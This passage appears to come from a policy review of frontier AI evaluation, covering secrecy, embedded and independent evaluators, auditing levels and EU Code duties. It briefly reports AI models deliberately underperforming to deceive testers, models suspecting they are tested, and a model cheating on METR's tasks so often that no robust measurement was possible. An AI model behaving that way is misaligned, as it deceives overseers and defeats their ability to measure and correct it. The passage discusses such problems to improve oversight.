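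Secrecy is an obstacle to some tests because developers don't want to hand over their models and evaluators don't want to reveal private questions, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in such tests. If this approach works at scale, secrecy will become a weaker excuse for not running them. It is already a poor reason for withholding results from regulators, because reports under the Code are confidential.

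Nobody can reliably follow some of the advice. Signatories to the Code must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Developers have no dependable way to do this, even when they can tell that a model suspects a test. The Code's drafters recognised that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". Uplift trials are also hard to do reliably, and even the trial with 153 novices was too small to detect a doubling of their chances of success.

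Good advice can also conflict. Bean and colleagues prefer newly built datasets to reused ones, because old questions may have leaked into training data and may not suit the new purpose. But new tests make models harder to compare. Running both old and new tests solves this when the benchmarks are cheap to run, but it can be expensive for agent tasks.

The first reading fits the omitted steps that would take few resources, and the second fits much of the shortfall in human trials, long agent tests and checks for deception. Both could apply to short testing periods, because the release date makes the advice impractical, but the developer sets that date.

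### Whether access produces evidence

Many proposals for better testing would give outsiders more access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. They argue that publishing more isn't enough, because some details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to check companies' claims using non-public information, much as financial auditors do.

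The paper proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which reflects the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. At the second, which it recommends that leading companies reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. The contributors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work under such a system, but these staff also know the problems of limited access first-hand.

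Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. It points out that testing only the final version of a model can't catch incidents that arise earlier in development, and misses weaknesses in the monitoring and procedures around the model. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but both points are sound.

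Companies have begun to accept some of this guidance. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the pledge.

However, an evaluator can have excellent access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a robust measurement because the model cheated so often. METR needed better tasks and a better scoring rule, which access couldn't provide.

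An outside auditor who reruns a company's preferred benchmark can confirm the score, but the benchmark may be wrong for the threat. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria. With enough time and money, an auditor could then replace a multiple-choice biology quiz with a practical task.

Evaluators also need to be independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's science and independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outsiders. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

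More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also say companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. The signatories want each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree, so that no single evaluator's choice of test decides the result.

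In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found gaps in the forum's separate standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment check, for instance, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The hardest problem to fix is future access, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back might soften a conclusion or choose a test that is unlikely to embarrass the company.

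Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. These promises protect an evaluator who has already found a problem, but they don't oblige a signatory to invite that evaluator to test its next model before release.
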